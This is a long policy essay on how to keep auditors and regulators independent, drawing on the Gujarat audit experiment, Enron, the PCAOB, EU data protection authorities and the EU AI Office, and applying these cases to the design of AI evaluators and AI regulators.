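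A long ban could also discourage experts from joining a regulator that already knows less than the companies it oversees. The European Central Bank reduces this deterrent by paying an allowance to some former staff while they are barred from taking certain jobs. An AI regulator could do the same for former staff who evaluated a particular developer, barring them only from working for that developer.

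## Auditors and raters paid by the firms they judge

Boeing's authorized representatives worked for the company whose aircraft they certified. In most markets, firms choose and pay even their outside auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news can lose the client. A field experiment in India measured how much this matters and what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

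Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in waste water and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing false reports.

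Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative for two years on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old rules and put 233, chosen at random, under new ones:

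- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

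The regulator approved these changes in advance and had people on the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. For chimney dust, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had put 73% of the plants just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

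The new rules cut this kind of false report by about 80%. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the dust limit, when the true figure was 14%. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants where the fund paid them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the gap shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

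Better audits reduced pollution only where a serious penalty was likely to follow. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

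The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new rules when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because an auditor whom nobody checks can take the extra money and still file false reports. Checks alone would be weak if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Two years may also be too short for auditors and the people checking them to start colluding.

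### Enron's auditor

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million. Roughly $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen could have lost both fees by refusing to approve Enron's accounts. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. One noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's transactions. Enron complained about him, and soon after the February discussion Andersen took him off Enron matters.

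Enron went bankrupt that December, weeks after admitting it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million. Andersen had destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

Enron supplied only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing one client, but the partners who handled Enron had built their careers on that account.

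The evidence that consulting income corrupts audits more generally is mixed. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found in 2002 that auditors of struggling companies were no less likely to warn of possible failure when the client paid them more for consulting. Banning consulting removes one way for a client to punish its auditor, but the client can still hire another auditor.

### Rating agencies before 2008

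Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled risky mortgages into securities and paid an agency to rate them. A bank that did not get the top rating, AAA, could try another agency (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). The US commission that investigated the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

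The agencies also made honest mistakes, such as underestimating the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite help separate error from conflict of interest. One found that, within a single agency, the staff who monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the business-minded team that rated new ones. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

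In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to create a board that would assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never created the board. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, made random assignment part of its audit rules in 2015.

### An overseer for the auditors

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Listed companies still pay their own auditors, but the auditors can no longer sell them most kinds of consulting. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation that inspects audit firms and can fine them or ban them from auditing listed companies.

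The SEC appoints the board's five members for staggered five-year terms and approves its rules and budget. Most of that budget comes from a levy on listed companies and, since 2010, on brokers and dealers. A company owes the levy whichever auditor it hires, so it can't punish the board by changing auditors.

The board's inspections seem to improve audits. Some countries have refused to admit its inspectors, so Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. He found in 2016 that the auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, though countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways.

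An auditor who knows which files the inspectors will open can tidy up those files and neglect the rest. In 2015 the audit firm KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB, the board that inspects audit firms. Sweet brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. A board employee who hoped for a job at KPMG leaked later lists, and KPMG staff reviewed those audits again. The firm reported the leak in 2017, and in 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the leak and over cheating by its auditors in training exams.

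The damage at KPMG came from information that former officials brought with them, rather than from officials going easy on a future employer, which is the usual worry about the revolving door. An evaluator who moved to an AI developer could likewise bring secret test questions, and the developer could then train its model to answer them correctly.

### Who can fire the overseer?

A small Nevada accounting firm that the PCAOB was investigating challenged the board in court. The 2002 law let the SEC remove board members only for good cause, and the Supreme Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Court ruled five to four that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control over the board. The Court let the board continue operating, but the SEC can now remove its members at will.

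For a while the board members still had some independence from the White House, because they answered to commissioners who seemed hard to fire. The ruling in *Slaughter* has probably ended that independence too.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have moved the work of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) into the SEC, but the Senate's rules kept the provision out of the final law. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026) reports that the board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'* reports that Atkins chose a retired partner from one of the four largest audit firms to replace her.

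The SEC also named three other new members. According to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, one received a term ending in October 2026, so that member would need the SEC's approval again within months to stay on. New administrations often replace the board, and the SEC removed the board's chair in 2021, under President Biden.

The SEC had also used its control of the board's money before it named the new members. In January 2026 it cut the board's budget for the year by 9.4% to $362.1 million and the levy by 18.4% to $306 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*. The inspection division lost $6 million and the enforcement division $4 million. The chair's salary fell from $672,676 to about $323,000. The new salary is still good, and the board had itself proposed a 20% cut, but CFO Brew's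 *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) points out that high pay was partly meant to attract experts from private firms.

Atkins called the SEC's oversight "a crucial check on the considerable authority that the Board holds", as quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). Someone should be able to question a regulator's spending. But Atkins had a lot of power over a supposedly independent body, since he could ask its chair to resign, choose a replacement and lead the vote on its budget.

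The effect on enforcement is not yet clear. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. According to *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026), the board created five specialist enforcement units in November, including one called "super intelligence".

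### Client dependence, shares and access in AI auditing

AI developers mostly choose their own outside evaluators, and they decide who gets early access to the next model. An evaluator may therefore soften its criticism even if the developer doesn't pay it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges similar to those of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes have already arisen over what such evaluators may publish.

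Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose safeguards in three areas:

- **Client dependence:** An audit firm should not rely on one client for a large share of its revenue. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15%, but the paper suggests that AI may need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers. Payment should never depend on the result.
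- **Shares:** The lead auditor should own no shares directly in the developer. Other team members should disclose any they hold. A stricter rule could exclude too many experts, since former employees of private AI companies often can't sell their shares quickly.
- **Access:** Auditors should see confidential material in proportion to the risk and to how much confidence the audit is meant to provide. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal.

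A limit on the share of revenue a firm can get from one client can be too strict for small firms and too loose for large ones. An evaluator with five developers as equal clients gets 20% of its income from each, which breaks a 15% limit. Andersen would have passed easily, because only 0.6% of its revenue came from Enron. A better rule would also cover the partner and team who do the work, and stop the firm from tying their pay or promotion to keeping the client.

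The paper describes four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the developer says. An audit at the second takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves. At the third level, which is not yet practical, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay for audits, but did not recommend one.

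They also want a body like the PCAOB to inspect AI auditors, and suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its board members. This would make it harder for one administration to replace most of the board, as the SEC did at the PCAOB, but the governments would first have to agree on whom to appoint.

### When the evidence is missing

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a compulsory fund, and that a separately governed administrator choose and pay the evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick its own. Evaluators could not sell the same companies advice on fixing the problems they found.

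The proposal would also make "insufficient evidence" a valid finding. Suppose a developer lets an evaluator test a finished model but withholds the records of how the model behaved inside the company. If the evaluator can only pass or fail the model, it may pass it on the tests it was able to run. Under the proposed rule, the evaluator would report that it could not reach a conclusion and explain what was missing. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access.

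Financial auditors can already decline to give an opinion, and the SEC does not accept a listed company's annual accounts if its auditor has done so. The Gujarat study shows why withholding information needs a consequence like this. Around 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the results suggest that heavily polluting plants under the old rules were especially likely to skip filing.

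Kalkar and colleagues would let regulators and courts decide the consequences of a finding of "insufficient evidence". Unless the law attaches a consequence, a developer expecting a bad result might well prefer that finding. The law could bar the release of a high-risk model until the developer supplies the missing material. Evaluators could also misuse the finding to avoid an awkward decision, so they should have to show that the missing material was necessary.

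### Three ways to pay

| Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who can punish an unwelcome result |
|---|---|---|
| The client | The client | The client, by hiring someone else or denying access to its next model |
| All developers, through a levy | An independent administrator | Whoever appoints the administrator or sets the levy |
| Taxpayers | A government agency | Legislators who vote the budget, and ministers who can replace the agency's head |

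Of the three, the levy protects best against pressure from a single developer. It protects less against pressure from the government, as the PCAOB's budget shows, or from the whole industry if developers lobby together for a smaller levy. A statute could reduce both risks by fixing the levy's formula for several years. The Gujarat experiment did not test this, because the researchers raised the money for the fund themselves.

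Public funding also ends auditors' financial dependence on the firms they judge. But a hostile administration can quickly stop a public body's work, as happened with inspectors general and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and government pay scales make it harder to hire AI experts.

A levy should be affordable. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that the most demanding audits could cost several million dollars a year. If ten developers each needed $5 million of auditing a year, the levy would have to raise $50 million annually, about a sixth of what the PCAOB collects.

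Insurers could pay the auditors instead. They lose money when they underestimate a risk, which gives them a reason to want honest audits. But an insurer cares only about losses it would have to cover, and the worst AI accidents might cost far more than its policies would pay out.

### Would assigned auditors still compete on quality?

A pooled fund can weaken auditors' incentive to do good work, because they no longer have to win clients. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Some clients want a credible audit, perhaps to reassure investors or customers.

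Auditors in Gujarat, though, competed mostly on price and leniency, which is why an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include. A fund can make auditors compete on accuracy instead. The Gujarat bonus did this by paying the best auditors 50% more than the worst. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the administrator consider reviews of an evaluator's past work when awarding new contracts, and compare prices only among bidders who meet the technical requirements.

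Purely random assignment would suit AI less well, because evaluators specialise and need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work. A fixed term of, say, three years would also stop the developer from dropping an evaluator after one bad report.

The harder problem is judging accuracy. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the dust from the same chimney again within days, but nobody has an equally simple way to check a claim that an AI model will not help someone build a weapon. If the administrator relies on expert opinion, evaluators may learn to please the experts, many of whom may have worked for the same few companies.

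Repeating some evaluations would help. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the fund for replication, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto. The administrator could give a second team the same model version and access, without telling the first team which of its evaluations would be repeated. If the second team found a dangerous capability that the first had missed, the first would have to explain why before receiving more work.

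## Data protection authorities in Europe

Every EU country has a data protection authority, a public body that checks how companies and government offices use personal information. These authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a large company's worldwide annual turnover. They have fined several of the largest US technology companies, and some have fined their own governments. They also act against AI developers, because training and running a model often involve personal data.

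### Complete independence

The GDPR requires each authority to act with "complete independence". Article 52 forbids members to take instructions from anybody and requires each country to give its authority enough money and staff. Article 53 lets parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body appoint members, but allows dismissal only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. Article 54 sets a minimum term of four years and lets each country decide whether members can be reappointed.

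These rules restrict removal much more tightly than appointment, so a government can still pick someone friendly, as many governments did with central bank governors.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, had worked out much of the standard under an earlier law. In 2010 it ruled against Germany because state governments supervised the authorities that checked private companies. IT World Canada's *EU takes tough stance on data protection* reports that the risk of political influence was enough to break the rule, without proof that a minister had interfered. This test is much easier to apply than a search for actual interference, which found nothing concrete at BaFin. In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the court objected that the Austrian authority's managing member and staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, one of the offices they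 were meant to check.

The most important ruling for designers is *Commission v Hungary* (2014). Hungary's parliament elected András Jóri as data protection commissioner in 2008 for a six-year term. The government replaced his office with a new authority from January 2012, and the president appointed Attila Péterfalvi to head it, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary violates EU law on ending data protection ombudsman's contract*. Hungary treated the change as a reorganisation, which let it end Jóri's term early without accusing him of wrongdoing.

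The court accepted that a country may reorganise its data protection authority, but held that it must still respect the head's term. Hungary could have let Jóri run the new body until 2014. A commentary on the case by the legal scholar Steve Peers (2014) describes the danger as "prior compliance", in which a commissioner who fears losing the job early may do what the government wants without being asked.

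The judgment supported Jóri's position, but he never returned to office and Péterfalvi kept the post. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, opened its case in January 2012, and the judgment came in April 2014, five months before Jóri's term would have ended. An AI statute could deal with this more directly by letting the sitting head lead any successor body for the rest of their term. A national court could then enforce the rule immediately.

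### How other authorities can overrule the lead regulator

A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one authority, in the country where it has its main European base. This is convenient for the company, but it could also lead companies to settle wherever the regulator is most lenient. The GDPR therefore gives the other authorities a say:

1. The lead authority investigates and sends the others a draft decision.
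2. They have four weeks to object, with reasons.
3. The lead authority either amends the draft or refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the heads of the national authorities sit.
4. The board votes, normally by a two-thirds majority, and the lead authority must issue a final decision that follows the result.

No minister votes at any stage, so a country's authority can be outvoted and still remain independent of politicians. The economists' case for having two bank supervisors also applies here, because a company that captured the lead authority would still have to persuade many of the others.

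The EDPB's list of binding decisions (2023) contains nine decisions of this kind. One concerned a French draft about the hotel group Accor, and the other eight concerned Irish drafts.

### Ireland's drafts

Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, LinkedIn and X have their European bases in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads most of the biggest cases. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the DPC received €29.12 million from the national budget in 2025 and had 295 staff at the end of the year. It had 27 staff in 2014.

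The board required changes in all eight Irish cases:

| Case | Irish draft | Change the board required | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, data breach, 2020 | Fine of about €135,000 to €275,000 | A higher fine | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, transparency, 2021 | Fine of €30 million to €50 million | A higher fine and more violations | €225 million |
| Instagram, children's data, 2022 | No finding that Meta lacked a legal basis | Add that finding | €405 million |
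| Facebook and Instagram, advertising, January 2023 (two decisions) | Accepted Meta's legal basis | Reject it and raise the fines | €390 million |
| WhatsApp, terms of service, January 2023 | Accepted Meta's legal basis | Reject it and add a fine | €5.5 million |
| Facebook, transfers to the US, May 2023 | Order to stop, without a fine | Add a fine | €1.2 billion |
| TikTok, children's data, September 2023 | No finding of unfair design | Add that finding | €345 million |

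The advertising cases did the most damage to the DPC's reputation. Meta argued that it could use people's data for personalised advertising because this was part of its contract with them. The DPC agreed, but ten other authorities objected, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission fines Facebook-parent company Meta €390m*. The board sided with the objectors. In July 2023 the CJEU also took a narrow view of the contract argument in a German case against Meta.

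The board had also told the DPC to open new investigations into how Meta's services used sensitive data. The DPC argued in court that the board could rule on a draft decision but could not order an authority to investigate something else. The EU's General Court rejected that argument in January 2025. It held that other authorities may object that an investigation was too narrow, and that the board may then order the lead authority to widen it. Without that power, a lenient regulator could protect a company by leaving potentially damaging issues out of its draft.

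The European Data Protection Board issued no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the board sees this as a sign of growing agreement among the authorities. Draft decisions from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) also seem to have become tougher. The DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million and Meta €251 million in 2024, and TikTok €530 million in 2025, without the board stepping in. It may now be tougher largely because the board could overrule it. In a smaller case in 2025, one authority objected to a draft about Microsoft, and the DPC revised it without a vote.

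### When the lead authority is slow

Other authorities can object only once the lead authority has drafted a decision. Consumer groups complained about Google's use of location data in 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an inquiry in February 2020 and fined Google €403 million in September 2026, as Duball reports in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*. Google said the fine concerned old policies it had since changed.

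Under the GDPR's emergency procedure for delays, an authority can impose temporary measures in its own country for up to three months and ask the board to make them permanent. Norway's authority, which takes part in the system although Norway is outside the EU, used the procedure against Meta in July 2023. It banned Meta's personalised advertising in Norway unless users consented, and began fining the company a million kroner (about €90,000) a day. In October the board told Ireland's authority to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

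In September 2025, France's authority fined Google €325 million over cookies and advertisements placed among users' emails. It did not need Ireland's agreement because it used separate privacy rules that have no lead authority. The campaign group NOYB had complained in August 2022, according to the EDPB's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025), so the case took about three years, compared with eight for the location data case.

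From April 2027, a new EU regulation will give lead authorities 15 months to finish most cross-border investigations, with a possible extension of 12 months. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board made plans for other authorities to lend resources to lead authorities (EDPB, 2026). These plans could matter as much as the deadline, because an understaffed authority can meet a deadline by investigating less.

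### €4.5 billion in fines, €20 million collected

By September 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, less than 0.5% of the total, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). In 2025 it collected only one fine, €125,000 from a public education board in Dublin that did not contest the penalty.

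Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) can collect a fine only after a court confirms it, and a company can delay confirmation by appealing. Niamh Sweeney, one of its three commissioners, said in 2026 that 13 of the DPC's 15 completed large inquiries were in litigation (Bracy, 2026, *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*). Companies can also delay payment by challenging decisions of the European Data Protection Board, which can raise fines, in the EU courts. In February 2026 the CJEU ruled that WhatsApp could sue the board directly over its 2021 decision.

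Some companies sue before the data protection authority has made a decision. In December 2025, Meta went to court over a preliminary draft in a case about a user's 2018 request for data.

Delay reduces the cost of a fine even if the company eventually loses its challenge. Google has challenged its €403 million fine, which covers conduct up to February 2020. If it loses and pays in 2030 without interest, after earning 8% a year on the money, the fine would cost it about €187 million in 2020 terms (403 ÷ 1.08¹⁰).

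The DPC argues that fines are not its most important tool. Sweeney pointed out that the DPC had made Instagram and TikTok set the accounts of under-18s to private by default, which protects users whether or not anyone pays a fine. But courts can suspend orders too. In April 2025 the DPC ordered TikTok to stop sending Europeans' data to China unless it complied with the GDPR within six months. TikTok said this would mean moving thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars, and in November the High Court suspended the order until it could hear TikTok's appeal. In December the Supreme Court agreed to hear the DPC's challenge to the suspension.

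The TikTok case also shows how much a regulator depends on what a company tells it. Throughout the inquiry, TikTok said it stored no European users' data in China. In April 2025, the month of the decision, it told the DPC that some data had been stored there, and the DPC had to open a second inquiry.

### Is the Irish authority captured?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, has long accused the DPC of failing to enforce the law against large technology companies. Its report on the first five years of the GDPR counted only eight final Irish decisions in cross-border cases, excluding complaints the DPC had settled amicably (ICCL, 2023). Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner who founded NOYB, said after the 2023 WhatsApp decision that the DPC had ignored the core of the case, even though the procedure had taken four and a half years.

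The DPC blames its workload and the courts. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) reports that the DPC complained in budget papers of an "(unfair) narrative" and noted that the European Commission had 270 staff and €55 million to enforce just one law, the Digital Services Act. The DPC had 280 staff and about half that money for all its work. Sweeney says that Irish judges examine very closely whether a regulator has followed fair procedures, which makes cases slower than in many other countries.

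The papers show that the DPC told the government a stronger DPC would build "confidence in Ireland's regulatory environment". Ireland relies heavily on corporation tax from US multinationals, and the DPC has to ask the government for money every year. Article 52 requires adequate resources but does not specify an amount.

The evidence for capture is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The early drafts were consistently softer on the companies than other authorities thought right. But nobody has shown that the companies caused this, and a cautious regulator that expected to lose in court might have written similar drafts. The later fines and more than 40 active court cases count against strong capture.

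Sweeney's appointment to a five-year term at the DPC, which began in October 2025, revived the argument. She had worked on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp from 2015 to 2021, then for the payments company Stripe. The Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission* reports that the interview panel included someone who had worked as a lawyer for big technology companies, and that a rival candidate complained about this.

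The ICCL complained to the European Commission that Ireland's process for appointing a data protection commissioner lacked safeguards for impartiality. The Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson replied that it had no power over such appointments. Ireland's justice department said it was "fully satisfied". The Commission would not examine how Ireland chose a commissioner, although it had taken Hungary to court for removing one early.

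Sweeney defends her appointment by arguing that regulators need people who know the industry, which research on the revolving door does not rule out. She and her two colleagues agreed that she would stay out of decisions on Meta and Stripe. From Bracy's report, the promise seems to cover only matters from the years she worked there. If so, she could help decide a case about something Meta did in 2026. A statute could prevent this by barring commissioners from all cases about a former employer for their whole term. Such a rule works best with a board of several members, because the others can still decide.

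### Quick orders against AI services

Italy's authority, the Garante, acted against AI services earlier than most other authorities. In February 2023 it stopped the chatbot Replika from using Italians' data, citing risks to children. At the end of March it did the same to ChatGPT. OpenAI had no base in the EU at the time, so no lead authority was responsible for it and Italy could act alone.

OpenAI blocked Italian users and then negotiated. ChatGPT returned four weeks later, after the company had explained more clearly how it used data, let people object to their data being used for training, and asked users to confirm their age.

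The fine that followed was much less effective. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI said this was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The Garante also fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025.

Orders are harder to enforce against a company with little to lose in the country. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop using Italians' data. DeepSeek had answered the Garante's questions by saying that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it.

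Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has also had its quickest successes with AI when it acted before or soon after a launch. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after the DPC said it had not received enough information. A year later, at the DPC's request, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and it resumed the plan in 2025 after making changes. In August 2024 the DPC took X to court over the training of its Grok model, and X agreed within days to suspend its use of the disputed data.

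The difference is probably due to how delay affects the company. A company waiting to launch a product loses money every week, so it has a reason to cooperate, whereas one contesting a fine keeps its money until the case ends. An AI regulator that can delay a release may therefore need fewer large fines, but it also needs fast court review, because a mistaken order would do harm just as quickly.

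Parliament elects the four members of the Garante's board for a single seven-year term, so nobody can use reappointment to influence them. In November 2025 the television programme *Report* raised questions about the board's expenses and its closeness to companies and politicians. Opposition parties called on the members to resign, but they refused. In January 2026 prosecutors in Rome placed all four under investigation for alleged embezzlement and corruption, and police searched the authority's offices. The members denied wrongdoing, and one resigned within days.

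An investigation does not prove wrongdoing, and Indonesia's police used similar accusations to attack the country's anti-corruption commission, the KPK. Even so, the affair shows a drawback of giving board members strong protection from removal. If a board loses public trust and will not resign, a government that follows the GDPR must wait for proof of serious misconduct before removing its members. Regular outside audits of members' expenses and published records of their meetings would make such disputes easier to settle without giving politicians a say in the board's decisions.

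### Fining the state

For years the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and many of them fell deep into debt when it demanded the money back. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million because officials had kept records of dual nationality that they no longer needed and had used applicants' nationality to select applications for extra checks. The records still covered 1.4 million people in May 2018. In April 2022 the authority fined the tax administration another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. More than 270,000 people were on the list, many without knowing it and some without good reason.

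The Dutch authority needed less courage to impose these fines because journalists and members of parliament had already exposed the scandal and the government had fallen. The fines also moved money from one part of the state to another. The more useful result was an official finding that the tax administration had discriminated, made by a body that ministers did not control.

The GDPR lets each country decide whether its authority can fine public bodies. Germany exempts most of them, so its authorities have to rely on orders and reprimands. In February 2023 the federal commissioner ordered the government's press office to close its Facebook page. The press office sued, and a court in Cologne ruled in its favour in July 2025.

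A reasonable argument for the German rule is that taxpayers pay a fine on a public body, while the officials responsible usually lose nothing. But the rule also lets the state escape a penalty that a private company would face for the same conduct. Ireland compromises by capping fines on most public bodies at €1 million.

In June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined the Department of Social Protection €550,000 because it had no valid legal basis for creating facial templates of people who applied for a public services card. The DPC also ordered the department to stop creating them within nine months unless it could find a valid legal basis. The department has appealed. It could easily afford the fine, but the order would force it to change how it checks the identity of everyone who applies for a card.

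## The EU AI Office, national AI authorities and AI safety institutes

Data protection authorities can act against AI developers only where personal data is involved. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers much wider risks, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to investigate companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Many other governments rely on safety institutes, which test models but can't punish anyone.

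### Part of the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than a separate agency. Under the definition in SpringLex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, any mention of the AI Office in the AI Act means the Commission.

| Body | Who chooses the head | Term | Who pays | Who can remove the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
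| AI Office | The Commission | None in the Act | The Commission, from the EU budget | The Commission, which can transfer its senior officials |
| National AI authority | Each country decides | Each country decides | The country, which must provide "adequate" resources | Each country decides |
| European Data Protection Supervisor, who checks EU institutions | Parliament and the member states' governments together | Five years, renewable once | Its own section of the EU budget | Only the EU's highest court, for serious misconduct or no longer meeting the conditions of the job |
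| UK AI Security Institute | The government | None in law | The science ministry | The government |

Only the Commission can fine a developer, so the director of the AI Office could not do so even if nobody could remove the director. Each member state nominates one of the 27 commissioners. They serve five-year terms, and the EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government. Parliament can dismiss all of them together with a two-thirds vote, and the Commission's president can make any one of them resign.

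This protects the Commission fairly well from any single European government. But the commissioners also negotiate trade with the United States and try to help Europe's AI industry grow, so they have reasons unrelated to the case to go easy on a developer. The AI Office has a similar mixture of jobs. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office's new lead scientific adviser will work on "innovation and adoption" as well as testing models. The Minerals Management Service had the same problem when it both earned money from offshore drilling and inspected the rigs.

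The EU could have created a separate agency instead of keeping enforcement inside the Commission. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compared the two options and preferred a hybrid. EU law makes it difficult to give an agency wide discretion. But an AI agency with narrowly defined powers seems possible, because the European Securities and Markets Authority already fines credit rating agencies.

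### What the Commission can demand

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the Commission can use in turn:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can order the developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

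If a developer offers to fix a serious risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. This is quicker than years of litigation, but it would achieve little if the Commission accepted vague promises.

The access rules are strong. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for everything the developer's employees can see, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the evaluators' work. This helps keep the test questions secret, and KPMG's use of leaked inspection lists showed why such secrecy is important.

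The rules on experts are looser. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in the past 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert.

The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation. Data protection authorities in Italy and Ireland got their fastest results from AI companies by using this kind of pressure.

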